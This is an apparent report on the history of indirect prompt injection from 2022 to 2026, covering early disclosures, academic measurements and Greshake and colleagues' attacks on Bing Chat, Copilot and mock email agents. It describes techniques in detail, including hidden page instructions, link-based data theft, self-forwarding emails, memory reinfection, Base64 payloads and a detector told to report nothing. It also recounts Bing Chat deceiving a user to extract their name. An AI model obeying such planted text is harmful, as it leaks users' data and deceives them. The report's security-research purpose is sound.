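# Indirect prompt injection: how researchers found it and how the AI safety community came to take it seriously, 2022 to 2026

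## What indirect prompt injection is

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, which writes by predicting what comes next in a text. The attacker doesn't need access to the software. They put instructions into something the model will probably read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. When the model reads it, it may follow those instructions as though they came from the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Nobody has found a complete fix, and there may not be one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells developers to plan for some risk always remaining.

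### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes one input, a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats. A product built on the model has to fit everything into that one input. The developer's instructions, called the "system prompt", usually come first and describe the job and the available tools. The user's request comes next, followed by whatever the product has fetched, such as search results or the text of a message. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that it all gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

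Gluing outside text into a prompt can cause trouble even without an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of blog posts begun in 2022, Willison (2025) describes someone demonstrating a question-answering tool on the documentation for one of his programs. The question was about the meaning of life. The tool's search step found nothing on that subject, so it fetched the closest match, a passage of release notes showing how to make a model play a witty gerbil. The passage went into the prompt, and the model played the gerbil.

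Developers insert special tokens, called role tags, to label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that tool outputs "should inform but not command". But a role tag is itself a token in the sequence, so its effect on the model's predictions depends on training, and no separate mechanism checks that the model follows the ranking.

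Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases in the language SQL. The attacker types query code into a web form, for example in the name field, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as code. David C thinks the comparison has become dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. Unlike a database, a language model isn't built to treat instructions and data differently, and training it to favour one over the other, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

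Ye and colleagues measured how much the tags achieve in practice by examining models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent with every tag removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, the probe gave the same passages a 2 percent probability of coming from the user. The style of the text had overridden its tag, and the same happened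 in several models when text that sounded like a user carried the tool tag.

The measure predicts how often attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least confusion about the source to 70 percent where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but a different attack in the same paper gives better evidence of a cause. When the researchers reworded the injected text so that it kept its argument but lost the style of the role it imitated, success fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. Probes need access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models, so the explanation is partly an inference for those models.

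### An inbox, step by step

Suppose that a user has an email assistant that can search mail, open files and send messages.

1. The user asks for a summary of today's inbox. The application sends the model the developer's instructions, the list of tools and this request.
2. The model writes a line in a fixed format that asks for today's messages. Ordinary code in the application recognises the line as a tool call, fetches ten messages and adds their full text to the sequence.
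3. Nine of the messages are harmless. The tenth comes from a stranger, and one sentence in it tells the assistant to find a certain contract and forward it to an outside address.
4. The application runs the model again on the longer sequence. The likeliest continuation may well be a summary. It may also be a call to the file tool, because the sequence now contains a request for a file and training has made the model good at doing what requests ask.
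5. If the model makes that call, the application opens the contract, as the user's permissions allow, and adds its text to the sequence.
6. The model calls the send tool with the stranger's address. The mail server accepts the message, which really does come from the user's account.
7. The model writes the summary. The user reads it and has no reason to suspect anything.

Nobody stole a password here, and every component except the model did what its designers intended.

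Step 4 does not always succeed, and with current models it often fails. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The ordinary version of the attack succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 percent. Those rates are for a ready-made injection, and a real attacker can keep rewriting it until something works. Willison therefore considers a defence that works 99 percent of the time a failure, because attackers will look for the remaining one percent.

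Without the send tool, the model may still obey the stranger and open the contract, but it can't carry out step 6. The contract can still leak if there is another way to get data out, and there often is. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can carry data to an attacker, because the address can contain the data. An injected instruction can even get the user to send the data, by having the assistant report a fake error and ask them to paste a block of scrambled text into a website. If all of these routes are blocked, the stranger can still corrupt the summary.

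If the assistant has the send tool again but is blocked from the private files instead, the contract is safe, but the stranger can still steal emails from the inbox, which may include password resets. If the assistant can see only the stranger's message, there is nothing left to steal, but the stranger might still get it to send mail in the user's name.

Willison condensed this reasoning into three conditions for data theft, which he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content is anything in the model's input that neither the user nor the developer wrote or vouched for. An email assistant can hardly avoid such content, because anyone who knows the address can send a message. Willison later acknowledged that the three conditions cover only theft. An assistant that can delete messages can do damage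 without sending anything out.

### The agent loop

The assistant in this example is an agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model writes a tool call, and the surrounding software executes it and appends the result. The model then runs again on everything so far, and this repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. ReAct was an early method of this kind. Greshake and colleagues describe it as having the model produce reasoning and actions in response to observations from its environment.

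An indirect prompt injection can do more damage in an agent than in a simpler LLM-integrated application (a product that feeds a model outside content and uses its output). A program that only fetches and summarises one page can return a bad summary, which does no further damage unless the user acts on it. An agent works in a loop, so a planted sentence in the third tool result can determine the fourth action, which can fetch more of the attacker's text. No person checks these actions unless the developer has built in an approval step. Most of what makes agents useful (more tools, more steps, less supervision) also makes a successful injection more valuable to the attacker.

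### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this pattern long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them. The software architect Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), where he told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which recorded how much computing time each customer had used, but ordinary users did not. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write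 to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler was using two sets of permissions at once, its own and the user's, and nothing in the request showed which set applied to the file. Hardy took the episode as proof that systems need "capabilities", a design in which a program that gives another program the name of a file must also pass on its own right to use that file. A user with no right to the billing file could not have passed that right to the compiler.

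The email assistant is in the compiler's position, with the stranger as the customer who names the wrong file. But the compiler received the file name as a separate input, so an engineer could attach a permission to it. The stranger's sentence instead arrives in the same stream as the user's request, and nothing in the model's tool call records which words led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to limit what a confused one can do. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the contract. The rule would also make the assistant less useful, since reading strangers' email and acting on it is much of what people want it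 for.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

People use "prompt injection" for at least three things. In direct prompt injection, the user types something that makes the model ignore the developer's instructions. Willison's example is a user getting a translation app to write a pirate poem. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm, and it doesn't require an application built on the model.

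| | Who attacks | Who suffers | Whose rules give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer of the application | The developer's |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who wrote some of the content | Usually the user | The user's and the developer's |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model's maker, or people whom the output helps to harm | The model maker's |

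The rows overlap. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a direct injection that overrides those rules is also a jailbreak. Techniques developed for jailbreaks can also break defences against injection.

People have never agreed on how to use the terms either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology placed jailbreaks under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which Willison, in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, called a misclassification. Sander Schulhoff of the teaching site Learn Prompting also classified jailbreaks this way until a discussion on X involving Willison and Greshake changed his mind. Some attacks fit none of the rows. In August 2026 Willison (2026) described an attack on a coding agent, then accepted a reader's objection that it was not a classic prompt injection because the model never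 followed an instruction from the malicious website.

Willison observes that developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking often conclude that it is an embarrassment for the model company and not their own problem. Confusion between the two terms also makes the history harder to trace, because a 2023 document that warns of "prompt injection" may have nothing to do with planted content.

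### Who noticed, and how anyone can tell

In this report, security researchers are people who study how an attacker can make a computer system act against its owners or users. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, company teams, institutes and forums whose stated concern is harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. To security researchers, an email assistant that follows injected instructions is a vulnerable product. The AI safety community has an additional reason to care, because the assistant is also a small example of an AI system pursuing a goal its user never gave it.

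Many people belong to both groups, and some work is hard to assign to either one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* starts from a 1975 paper on access control and gets its answer by probing a network's internal representations, a method that AI safety researchers use heavily. Any claim that one community saw the problem before the other has to account for this overlap.

Awareness can only be inferred from dated records. A paper shows what its authors knew by the day they posted it, but not whether anyone read it. Company documents include launch posts and system cards, in which developers report a model's tests and risks at release. A measurement of prompt injection in a system card is stronger evidence of awareness than a written warning, because it means someone had the job of measuring it. Government bodies publish guidance and, later, their own tests. Discussion on blogs and on forums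 such as LessWrong, where much of the AI safety community argues in public, shows which ideas people took up or passed over.

Companies learn of vulnerabilities in private and may say nothing for months, so the absence of a public document does not prove that nobody knew. Searching for a single phrase will also miss some documents, because US government testers write "agent hijacking" where most researchers write "indirect prompt injection".

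## Prompt injection in 2022, before the indirect form had a name

In 2022 many developers were building products on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold access to over the internet. A typical product combined a fixed instruction with the user's text and sent them to OpenAI as one prompt. Several people found that year, apparently without knowing of one another, that the user's text could override the fixed instruction.

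### A private report and a tweet, May 2022

The earliest dated report comes from Preamble, an American AI safety startup. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026), the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a flaw in how GPT-3 handled classification, the task of assigning a label to something. An instruction slipped into the prompt could make the model give whatever label the attacker chose. Preamble called the flaw "command injection". OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day, and on 19 May it suggested ways to reduce the risk.

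Preamble then kept quiet, following the usual practice of telling the vendor first and leaving time for a repair. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, GPT-3 had no quick fix, so the flaw was still there when other people found it months later. Preamble made its report public on 22 September 2022, when the subject was already widely discussed on Twitter. The next day Jonathan Cefalu, one of its founders, commented under *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, that he had been the first to discover the problem.

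The dates come from Preamble, which sells AI security. But its account is specific, and the security firm NCC Group accepted it in December 2022, crediting Cefalu with the first report and Riley Goodside with the first public release. The email to OpenAI does not rule out that someone, at OpenAI or elsewhere, had noticed the flaw earlier.

The words "prompt injection" appeared in public ten days after that email. On 13 May, Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked about services built on GPT-3, "is it possible to do the equivalent of sql injection?" The user suggested making the model treat its task as complete and then asking it to repeat its original instruction. The tweet included no demonstration and had little visible effect at the time. Willison (2025) credited it with coining the term four months before he did.

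### September 2022

Goodside, who was posting his GPT-3 experiments on Twitter, made the attack public around 11 September. In his first example, the prompt asked GPT-3 to translate text from English to French. The text was an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the application's part of the prompt that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, along with an instruction to translate it anyway. GPT-3 still printed the taunt.

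On 12 September Willison wrote up these examples in a post called *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name, and argued that this was a security exploit, not just an academic trick. He added his own attack, which got GPT-3 to reveal the developer's instruction along with its answer. He expected some startups to depend on a carefully written prompt, which anyone could now try to copy by typing a sentence.

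Three days later, a real target appeared when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. People immediately began writing tweets that gave it orders. Different tweets got the bot to threaten the president, accuse a senator of being the Zodiac Killer, and disclose its instruction to be positive about remote work. Willison noticed that the attacks spread quickly because people who couldn't program could copy one that worked and change the wording. On 16 September, the technology site Hackaday covered the story in *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) and repeated Willison's comparison with SQL injection.

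### The analogy and the fix it suggested

The standard protection against SQL injection is the parameterised query, which keeps the user's text separate from the query. Willison wanted the same thing for GPT-3, with one parameter for the instruction and others for data that the model would treat differently. He wrote that he had no idea how feasible this was. Niel Thiart pointed out to him almost immediately that OpenAI already offered an editing model with separate fields for the instruction and the input, and that text in the input field could still take over the model. Separate fields are not enough if the model still treats the contents of both as possible instructions.

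Goodside tried to create the separation through formatting. He told GPT-3 that the English text would arrive as a quoted string, in a notation that programs use to exchange data, and this time the model translated the attack instead of obeying it. Brian Mastenbrook soon found a way around this. His input appeared to close the quotation, supplied a finished French translation, and then gave a new order for "the next translation". The trick closely resembles Willison's example of SQL injection, in which the attacker's username contains a quotation mark that the database takes as the end of the name. It also makes the task look complete, as @himbodhisattva had suggested in May. Correct quoting defeats the attack on a database because the database has fixed rules for deciding where a quoted string ends, whereas GPT-3 could only predict what text usually comes next.

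By 16 September Willison's amusement had turned to concern, and he titled his next post *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*. He quoted the programmer known as Glyph, who argued that defences against SQL injection work because the attack exploits a syntax mistake that can be corrected. A prompt in English has no formal syntax to correct. No number of passed tests could rule out a phrasing that nobody had tried, and each new version of the model might respond differently to phrasings that had already been tested.

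Many people proposed defences that relied on a language model. Some wanted a model to check the incoming text for an attack or the output for signs of a takeover, and others wanted to reword the prompt, for instance by putting the developer's instruction last. Willison answered them the next day in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. His favourite counterexample came from Marco Buono, whose input hijacked a translation and also told any injection detector to report that nothing had happened. GPT-3, acting as the detector, did so. The checking model has to read the attacker's words to judge them, so it is open to the same attack. A strict filter would also block innocent text. Willison wrote that a translation service with such a filter could not translate his own blog post about prompt injection.

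Willison partly accepted the case for filters, which is that they stop many attacks and that most security measures are imperfect. He thought a defence that worked 95 percent of the time might be enough for some applications, and that in others a person could approve the dangerous actions. But he objected to relying on such a defence where an attacker who got through could do real harm, and he suggested that some systems "should not be built at all" until a robust solution existed.

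He also suspected that the problem was very hard, because AI companies must already know about it and would have fixed it if they could. Five days later, Preamble disclosed that it had reported the flaw to OpenAI more than four months earlier, which was consistent with his suspicion.

Cefalu favoured separating instructions from data inside the model. Replying to a commenter on Schneier's blog who had blamed the problem on computers keeping both in the same memory, he promoted the phrase "Harvard Architecture Language Model", after a computer design with a separate memory for each. His comment did not explain how to build such a model. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his first post saying that separate parameters looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current language models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later rejected the SQL comparison for much the same reason.

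### The first academic tests

Preamble funded the first paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, September 2022). The researchers wrote 40 prompts that asked a model to classify something, and recorded its answers. They then added an instruction to ignore what came before and classify the item as something quite different. A person checked whether the meaning of the answer had changed.

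The answer changed in 42.5 percent of cases on BERT, and in 67.5 percent on both RoBERTa and ALBERT. These models are older and much smaller than GPT-3. They work by filling in a missing word, and nobody had trained them to follow instructions. When a prompt contains the attacker's preferred word, such a model may produce it because it is nearby, rather than because the prompt commands it. The rates are therefore weak evidence about prompt injection in GPT-3. For that model, Branch and colleagues give only one screenshot, which shows the attacker's label with a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the correct one.

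Their more useful finding is that automatic measures of text quality mostly rated the corrupted output as nearly identical to the original when applied to the whole sequence. These measures score how closely two passages resemble each other, and one wrong label changes the meaning of a sentence while leaving almost all of its words in place. A company that relied on such scores to catch bad output would have missed most of these attacks.

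The first systematic test of prompt injection on GPT-3 appeared on 17 November. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications, such as one for correcting grammar, and put an attack where the user's text would go. Each attack tried to make the model either abandon its task and print a particular phrase ("goal hijacking") or print the developer's instructions ("prompt leaking"). Their program, PromptInject, assembled attacks from interchangeable parts (the wording of the order, a row of characters separating it from the developer's text, the phrase to print), so they could change one part and see the effect.

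Goal hijacking succeeded in 58.6 percent of attempts on text-davinci-002, then the most capable version of GPT-3, when the attack used a ten-character separator, and in 43.6 percent without one. The rate also depended on the phrase the attack told the model to print. The 58.6 percent was for a hateful sentence, compared with 70 percent for a harmless one and 49.3 percent for a call to violence. Prompt leaking was harder. Telling the model to print its instructions worked 2.9 percent of the time, but asking it to spell-check them instead raised this to 23.6 percent.

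Perez and Ribeiro also ran the hijacking attack on older and smaller versions:

| GPT-3 version | Goal hijacking succeeded |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 (smallest) | 13.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 29.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 23.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | 30.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.6% |

Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. That is plausible, because an attack written as an instruction needs a model that follows instructions well. But the evidence comes from one family of models, and the attack success rates don't rise steadily with size. The biggest jump, 28 percentage points, is between two versions of davinci, so how OpenAI made the newer one probably mattered more than size. The headline rates also come from the best attack settings they found, and a more patient attacker might have found better ones.

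Perez and Ribeiro presented this work at the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where it won a best paper award. They called PromptInject a "prosaic alignment framework", borrowing the AI safety community's term for work on making AI systems built with present methods do what people intend. So at least some AI safety researchers had encountered prompt injection within about two months of Willison's post, though the attacker in the paper was a malicious user.

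### Had anyone described instructions in third-party content?

In the documents from 2022, the attacker generally types into the application. Willison named the untrusted text "user_input" in his sample code. On 17 September he asked whether anyone should care if a user types something malicious and privately gets a weird answer. Usually it doesn't matter, because only the attacker is affected. It does matter if the malicious words came from a web page and the user never saw them, but none of the four posts in Willison's 2022 series describes that attack.

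Willison's general statements were broad enough to include the indirect form. He blamed the problem on combining a prompt with "untrusted input from elsewhere", and in December he described applications that join trusted and untrusted prompts. He also imagined a translation service whose filter refused to translate a blog post full of attack text, though the person asking for the translation need not have written any of that text. He used the example to show that filters block innocent requests, and didn't ask what the post might do to a translator without a filter.

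The Twitter bot fits the definition of direct injection better, because the strangers who overrode its developer's instructions were also the users it was there to answer, and there was no separate user for them to turn it against. It was still the closest case to indirect injection in practice, since it picked up public text from strangers and acted on it with nobody watching.

Two blog comments complicate this history. On 22 September a reader of Schneier's blog asked whether prompt injection wasn't an AI version of a Microsoft Word macro, and blamed both on obeying commands found inside untrusted data. Word macros often arrive in documents sent by other people, so the comparison closely fits the indirect form, though the reader did not describe an attack. The other comment, by someone at Preamble on the newsletter Latent Space, described an attacker whose text tells an automated moderator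 to mark harmful material as harmless. This is indirect injection, because the attacker writes the content but somebody else runs the system. The comment's date is uncertain, so it cannot establish that Preamble had the idea before 2023.

Preamble made the earliest known report of prompt injection, and @himbodhisattva made the earliest known use of the term. The February 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues has the strongest claim to being the first full public description of the indirect form, but an older document could overturn that claim. The classification that Preamble wrote to OpenAI about in May 2022 has an obvious use in moderation, and Preamble may have seen that connection at the time. Before 2023, anyone building a model that read web pages also had reason to worry about what those pages might contain, but might not have published that concern.

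## The first paper on indirect prompt injection, February to May 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with Bing Chat, a chatbot that searched the web and read the results before answering. Anyone whose web page the chatbot read could now attack it, whereas in the attacks of 2022 the attacker had usually been the person typing.

On 23 February, six researchers in Saarbrücken, Germany, published *More than you've asked for*, the first full account of how indirect prompt injection could work. They had tested their attacks almost entirely on mock-ups. On 5 May they posted a heavily revised version, *Not what you've signed up for*, which reported attacks on Bing Chat itself. Both versions share one entry in the preprint archive, so it is easy to credit the February paper with evidence the team didn't yet have.

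### One week in February

The idea came from Kai Greshake, who was at Saarland University and worked for sequire technology, a security startup. Christoph Endres, the startup's founder, recalls in CISPA's *How the Startup Sequire Technology Is Shaping Security Standards for Language Models* that Greshake rang him one evening to say he had found something "too big for my blog". Endres phoned that same night to arrange a meeting with experts at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the CISPA researchers who joined the project, told Koltermann (2023), in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers*, that Greshake and Endres arrived in mid-February with a hypothesis and that the first experiments supported it. The other three authors were Shailesh Mishra, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz.

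Abdelnabi said in an April interview, CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023), that the team did all the experiments and wrote the paper in one week. The team's code repository, Greshake's *New ways of breaking app-integrated LLMs* (2023), dates from 19 February, four days before the paper appeared, which is consistent with her account.

The team in Germany did not yet have access to Bing Chat and could not connect their own programs to ChatGPT. They worked instead with text-davinci-003, the newest version of GPT-3, and wrote mock tools for it. When the model called these tools, the search tool returned a Wikipedia article that the team had doctored, and the email tool returned a message they had written. In *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for a talk that summer, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) describe the attacks at this stage as "speculative".

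Greshake opened the repository's description with a quotation from the writer Gwern Branwen, who had commented on Bing Chat on LessWrong. Gwern compared retrieval, the fetching of outside text for a model to read, to "downloading random new unsigned blobs of code from the internet" and running them with full privileges. He added that adversaries had written many of them. Greshake wrote in his March 2023 essay *The Dark Side of LLMs* that Gwern made the comment before the paper came out. The comment contains the central idea of indirect injection but does not describe a specific attack or report a test.

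In May the team called it a "grey area" whether they had found a completely new vulnerability, since people already knew how easily a prompt could steer a model. They claimed that their way of delivering the prompt and their account of what could follow were new. In the CISPA interview, Endres goes further and credits the team with the meme of telling a chatbot to forget its previous instructions, but Goodside had made that kind of command famous five months earlier.

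### The February demonstrations

The best-known demonstration began with a user asking when Albert Einstein was born. The mock search tool returned the doctored Wikipedia article, which contained a short instruction in a comment that readers of the page would not see. The instruction was to drop the question and search for a meaningless keyword instead. That search returned the attacker's full instructions, which were to talk like a pirate. The assistant then gave Einstein's correct date of birth in a pirate accent.

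The accent was a harmless way to see whether the attack had worked. The team split the attack into two stages so that only the first instruction had to fit unnoticed into somebody else's page. The second could be as long and blatant as the attacker liked. The team also wanted to answer the objection that a model would overlook a planted sentence in a long document, and they reported success with an injection that made up only 1.8 percent of the model's input.

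Another demonstration began with an assistant the attacker had already taken over. The injected text told it to fetch new instructions from the attacker's server each time the user asked something. Criminals who run networks of infected computers use the same arrangement so they can change their orders after the infection. The team had difficulty getting GPT-3 to keep fetching instructions over several exchanges, but they expected better models to manage it.

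The researchers also gave an assistant a simple way to save notes, to imitate long-term memory. An injection made it save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation. It then read its notes and resumed its pirate persona. Starting a new conversation, the obvious remedy for a misbehaving chatbot, would not have removed this injection.

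The mock email assistant could read messages, look up contacts and send mail. The team gave it an email, disguised as a party invitation, that asked it to send a new message with the same instructions to everyone in the address book. The assistant found three contacts and sent the message. A computer program that copies itself from victim to victim is called a worm, and the May version lists "worming" among the threats. But the log the team printed in February ends with confirmation that the message was sent, and no second assistant read it. The copy also had an unfilled placeholder where the message should have repeated itself, so a recipient's assistant would have had to work out what belonged there. The demonstration shows only one act of forwarding. A later experiment examined whether such a message keeps spreading.

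All of these assistants were agents, if very simple ones, so agents were in the research on indirect injection from the beginning.

Two of the February tests used real products. One was on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, based partly on other files the programmer has open. The team put an injection in a comment in one file, opened it beside another, and got Copilot to change its suggestion in the second file. The attack became much less effective when they embedded the comment in a larger application. They also could not tell how often a planted comment would reach the model in ordinary use, because Copilot's method for choosing which code to read was secret.

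They also conceded that a programmer who imports an attacker's package has already given the attacker a way to run code. The comment still helps the attacker because it is hard to find. Automated tests ignore comments, so someone would have to read the file to notice it. Greshake was more confident in his March essay, where he wrote that an attacker who controlled part of what Copilot saw could do "pretty much anything". The paper's result doesn't support that claim for large projects.

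The other real product was ChatGPT. The team pasted in a long article with one instruction in the middle, and ChatGPT answered every later question as a pirate. This only imitated retrieval, since a person pasted in the text. But it was relevant to a question the team regarded as open, whether training a model on people's ratings of its answers would stop injections. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way, and it still followed the injected instruction.

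### Bing Chat in March

The team got access to Bing Chat soon after they posted the February version. Greshake described the first results in early March in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. A preview version of Microsoft's Edge browser could open Bing Chat in a sidebar and, if the user allowed it, let the chatbot see the current web page. The team made a page with an instruction in font size zero that told Bing Chat to become a pirate with a secret agenda, which was to find out the user's real name. Greshake explained on the page for the demonstration that the user only had to talk to Bing Chat while the website was open, and did not have to ask about it.

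Bing Chat could not send email, so the injection made it offer a link whose address contained the user's name. Clicking the link sent the name to the attacker's server, which could then redirect the user to the page they expected, so they might never notice. The paper gives the example of a government that might want to identify journalists who work on sensitive subjects. It could plant the text on a page those journalists were likely to visit and have the chatbot ask for their names.

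Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. Greshake reported that by 21 March Microsoft had stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on the GitHub domain that hosted the demonstration. That disabled the online copy, but anyone who downloaded the page and opened it from their own computer could still run the attack.

Greshake also published a screenshot in which Bing Chat found the Vice article in a search and began to imitate the name-stealing attack it described on the user. The article contained no injection, and Greshake could not say why this happened. One screenshot is weak evidence, but if he read it correctly, a model can pick up an attack from a description of one. A filter that searches web pages for commands would not have flagged the article.

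### Delivery routes and harms in the May version

In the May version, Greshake and colleagues describe an attacker who can only write text and get it to the model, and they distinguish four ways of delivering it.

With passive delivery, the attacker publishes the text and waits for the application to retrieve it. They can improve their chances with the tricks websites use to climb search rankings, a possibility Abdelnabi also raised in the CyberWire interview. With active delivery, they send the text to the target, for instance in an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. User-driven delivery relies on the victim to copy something from the attacker's page and paste it into a chatbot. Hidden delivery conceals the injection by splitting it into stages, encoding it or putting it into an image. An attacker can combine hidden delivery with any of the other three.

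The paper also sorts the possible harms into six classes. Between February and May the team demonstrated something in each:

| Harm | Demonstration | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coaxing out the user's real name | Bing Chat |
| Fraud | Asking for credit card details to place a supposed order | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Forwarding the injection to every contact | Mock email assistant |
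| | Recommending a harmful link | Bing Chat |
| Intrusion | Fetching new orders from the attacker, and reinfection from stored notes | Mock assistants |
| | Changing code suggestions | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | Hiding a newspaper and denying a well-known fact | Bing Chat |
| Availability | Causing time-outs and useless searches | Bing Chat |

The team used mock-ups to test the attacks in which the assistant acts without the user, by sending mail or storing notes. By then it had rebuilt the mock-ups on GPT-4, OpenAI's newer and more capable model. The attacks on Bing Chat changed what the user read, and most did harm only if the user then believed, clicked on or typed something. The attacks differed because Bing Chat could not send mail at the time, and the team had no access to Microsoft's office assistant or to the plugins that gave ChatGPT new tools.

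Even when testing Bing Chat, the researchers used pages stored on their own computers, which they opened while talking to the chatbot in the sidebar. They put no injections on the public web, so nobody else's chatbot could come across one. This was responsible, but it meant that they never tested passive delivery through a real search. They argued that passive delivery would work because people had already put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal websites, and some of its answers had changed as a result.

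### Wrong answers with real citations

The tests of manipulated content were new in May. One injection told Bing Chat not to use *The New York Times*. When the user asked for US news headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When the user asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat answered that the paper was known for misinformation and had lost its credibility. In one session it cited as evidence an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, which had nothing to do with credibility. When asked for more evidence, it summarised a Wikipedia article about the newspaper's controversies and listed corrections that the newspaper had published.

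Bing Chat had found this evidence by running its own searches for material that supported the claim; the injection had contained none of it. One of the team's main observations was that an injection may influence a model's further tool calls, and that the results then reinforce the injection. Checking the sources would not necessarily help the user, because the pages were real and some of what they reported was true.

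Another injection told Bing Chat to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Bing Chat complied, and misreported an article from its search results. Without the injection, it summarised the same article correctly. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to a controlled experiment, but the team could not tell whether the injection alone had caused the error. Bing Chat's earlier false answers were also part of the conversation, and they may have made further errors more likely.

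The team also warned of defamation and undisclosed advertising. They chose not to demonstrate defamation because an example could cause harm.

The availability attacks were meant to make Bing Chat useless. One injection gave it a loop of pointless work before each answer, and it often timed out. Another was an instruction to begin its sentences with a special token that marks the end of a text, after which it often returned links with no answer. Telling it not to search "often succeeded, although not consistently". A subtler injection had it replace letters in its search query with lookalike characters from other alphabets. The query Bing Chat displayed would have looked normal to the user, but the search engine found only irrelevant pages. Sometimes Bing Chat then made up an answer and cited those pages as its source.

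### What the team observed

An attacker using indirect prompt injection does not have to plan every step in advance, as a programmer of ordinary malicious software does. In the name-stealing demonstration, the injection gave Bing Chat a goal but did not specify how to persuade the user. Bing Chat told the user that the regular chatbot was offline because of technical difficulties. That excuse does not appear in the part of the injection that Vice printed, so Bing Chat may well have invented it. The team also reported that their injections often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was needed to write them.

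Greshake's second point was that Microsoft's filters intervened when a user typed a well-known jailbreak but let the same kind of text through when it arrived in a web page. He had no access to Bing Chat's code, but he guessed from its behaviour that an outer layer checked what the user typed and what the chatbot wrote back. Imitating the format in which Bing Chat labelled its own system messages was enough to make the chatbot comply with text in a web page.

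Checking web pages with the same filter would still have let some attacks through. The team encoded one of their attacks in Base64, a standard way of representing data as plain letters and digits, and put it on a page with a short request to decode it. To the team's surprise, Bing Chat decoded the text and then followed the instructions in it, although they had not told it to.

Abdelnabi told CyberWire that the attacks worked "so much better when we have better models". The team had predicted this in the February version. GPT-3's output often strayed from the attacker's goal, and they argued that larger models with room for more text would follow instructions better, including an attacker's. Perez and Ribeiro had drawn a similar conclusion about direct injection, with stronger evidence. Bing Chat and the team's mock assistants differed in much more than the model, and nobody counted successful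 attacks on either. The pattern also did not hold indefinitely, since the ready-made injections that Ye and colleagues tried in 2026 mostly failed.

### What the paper did not measure

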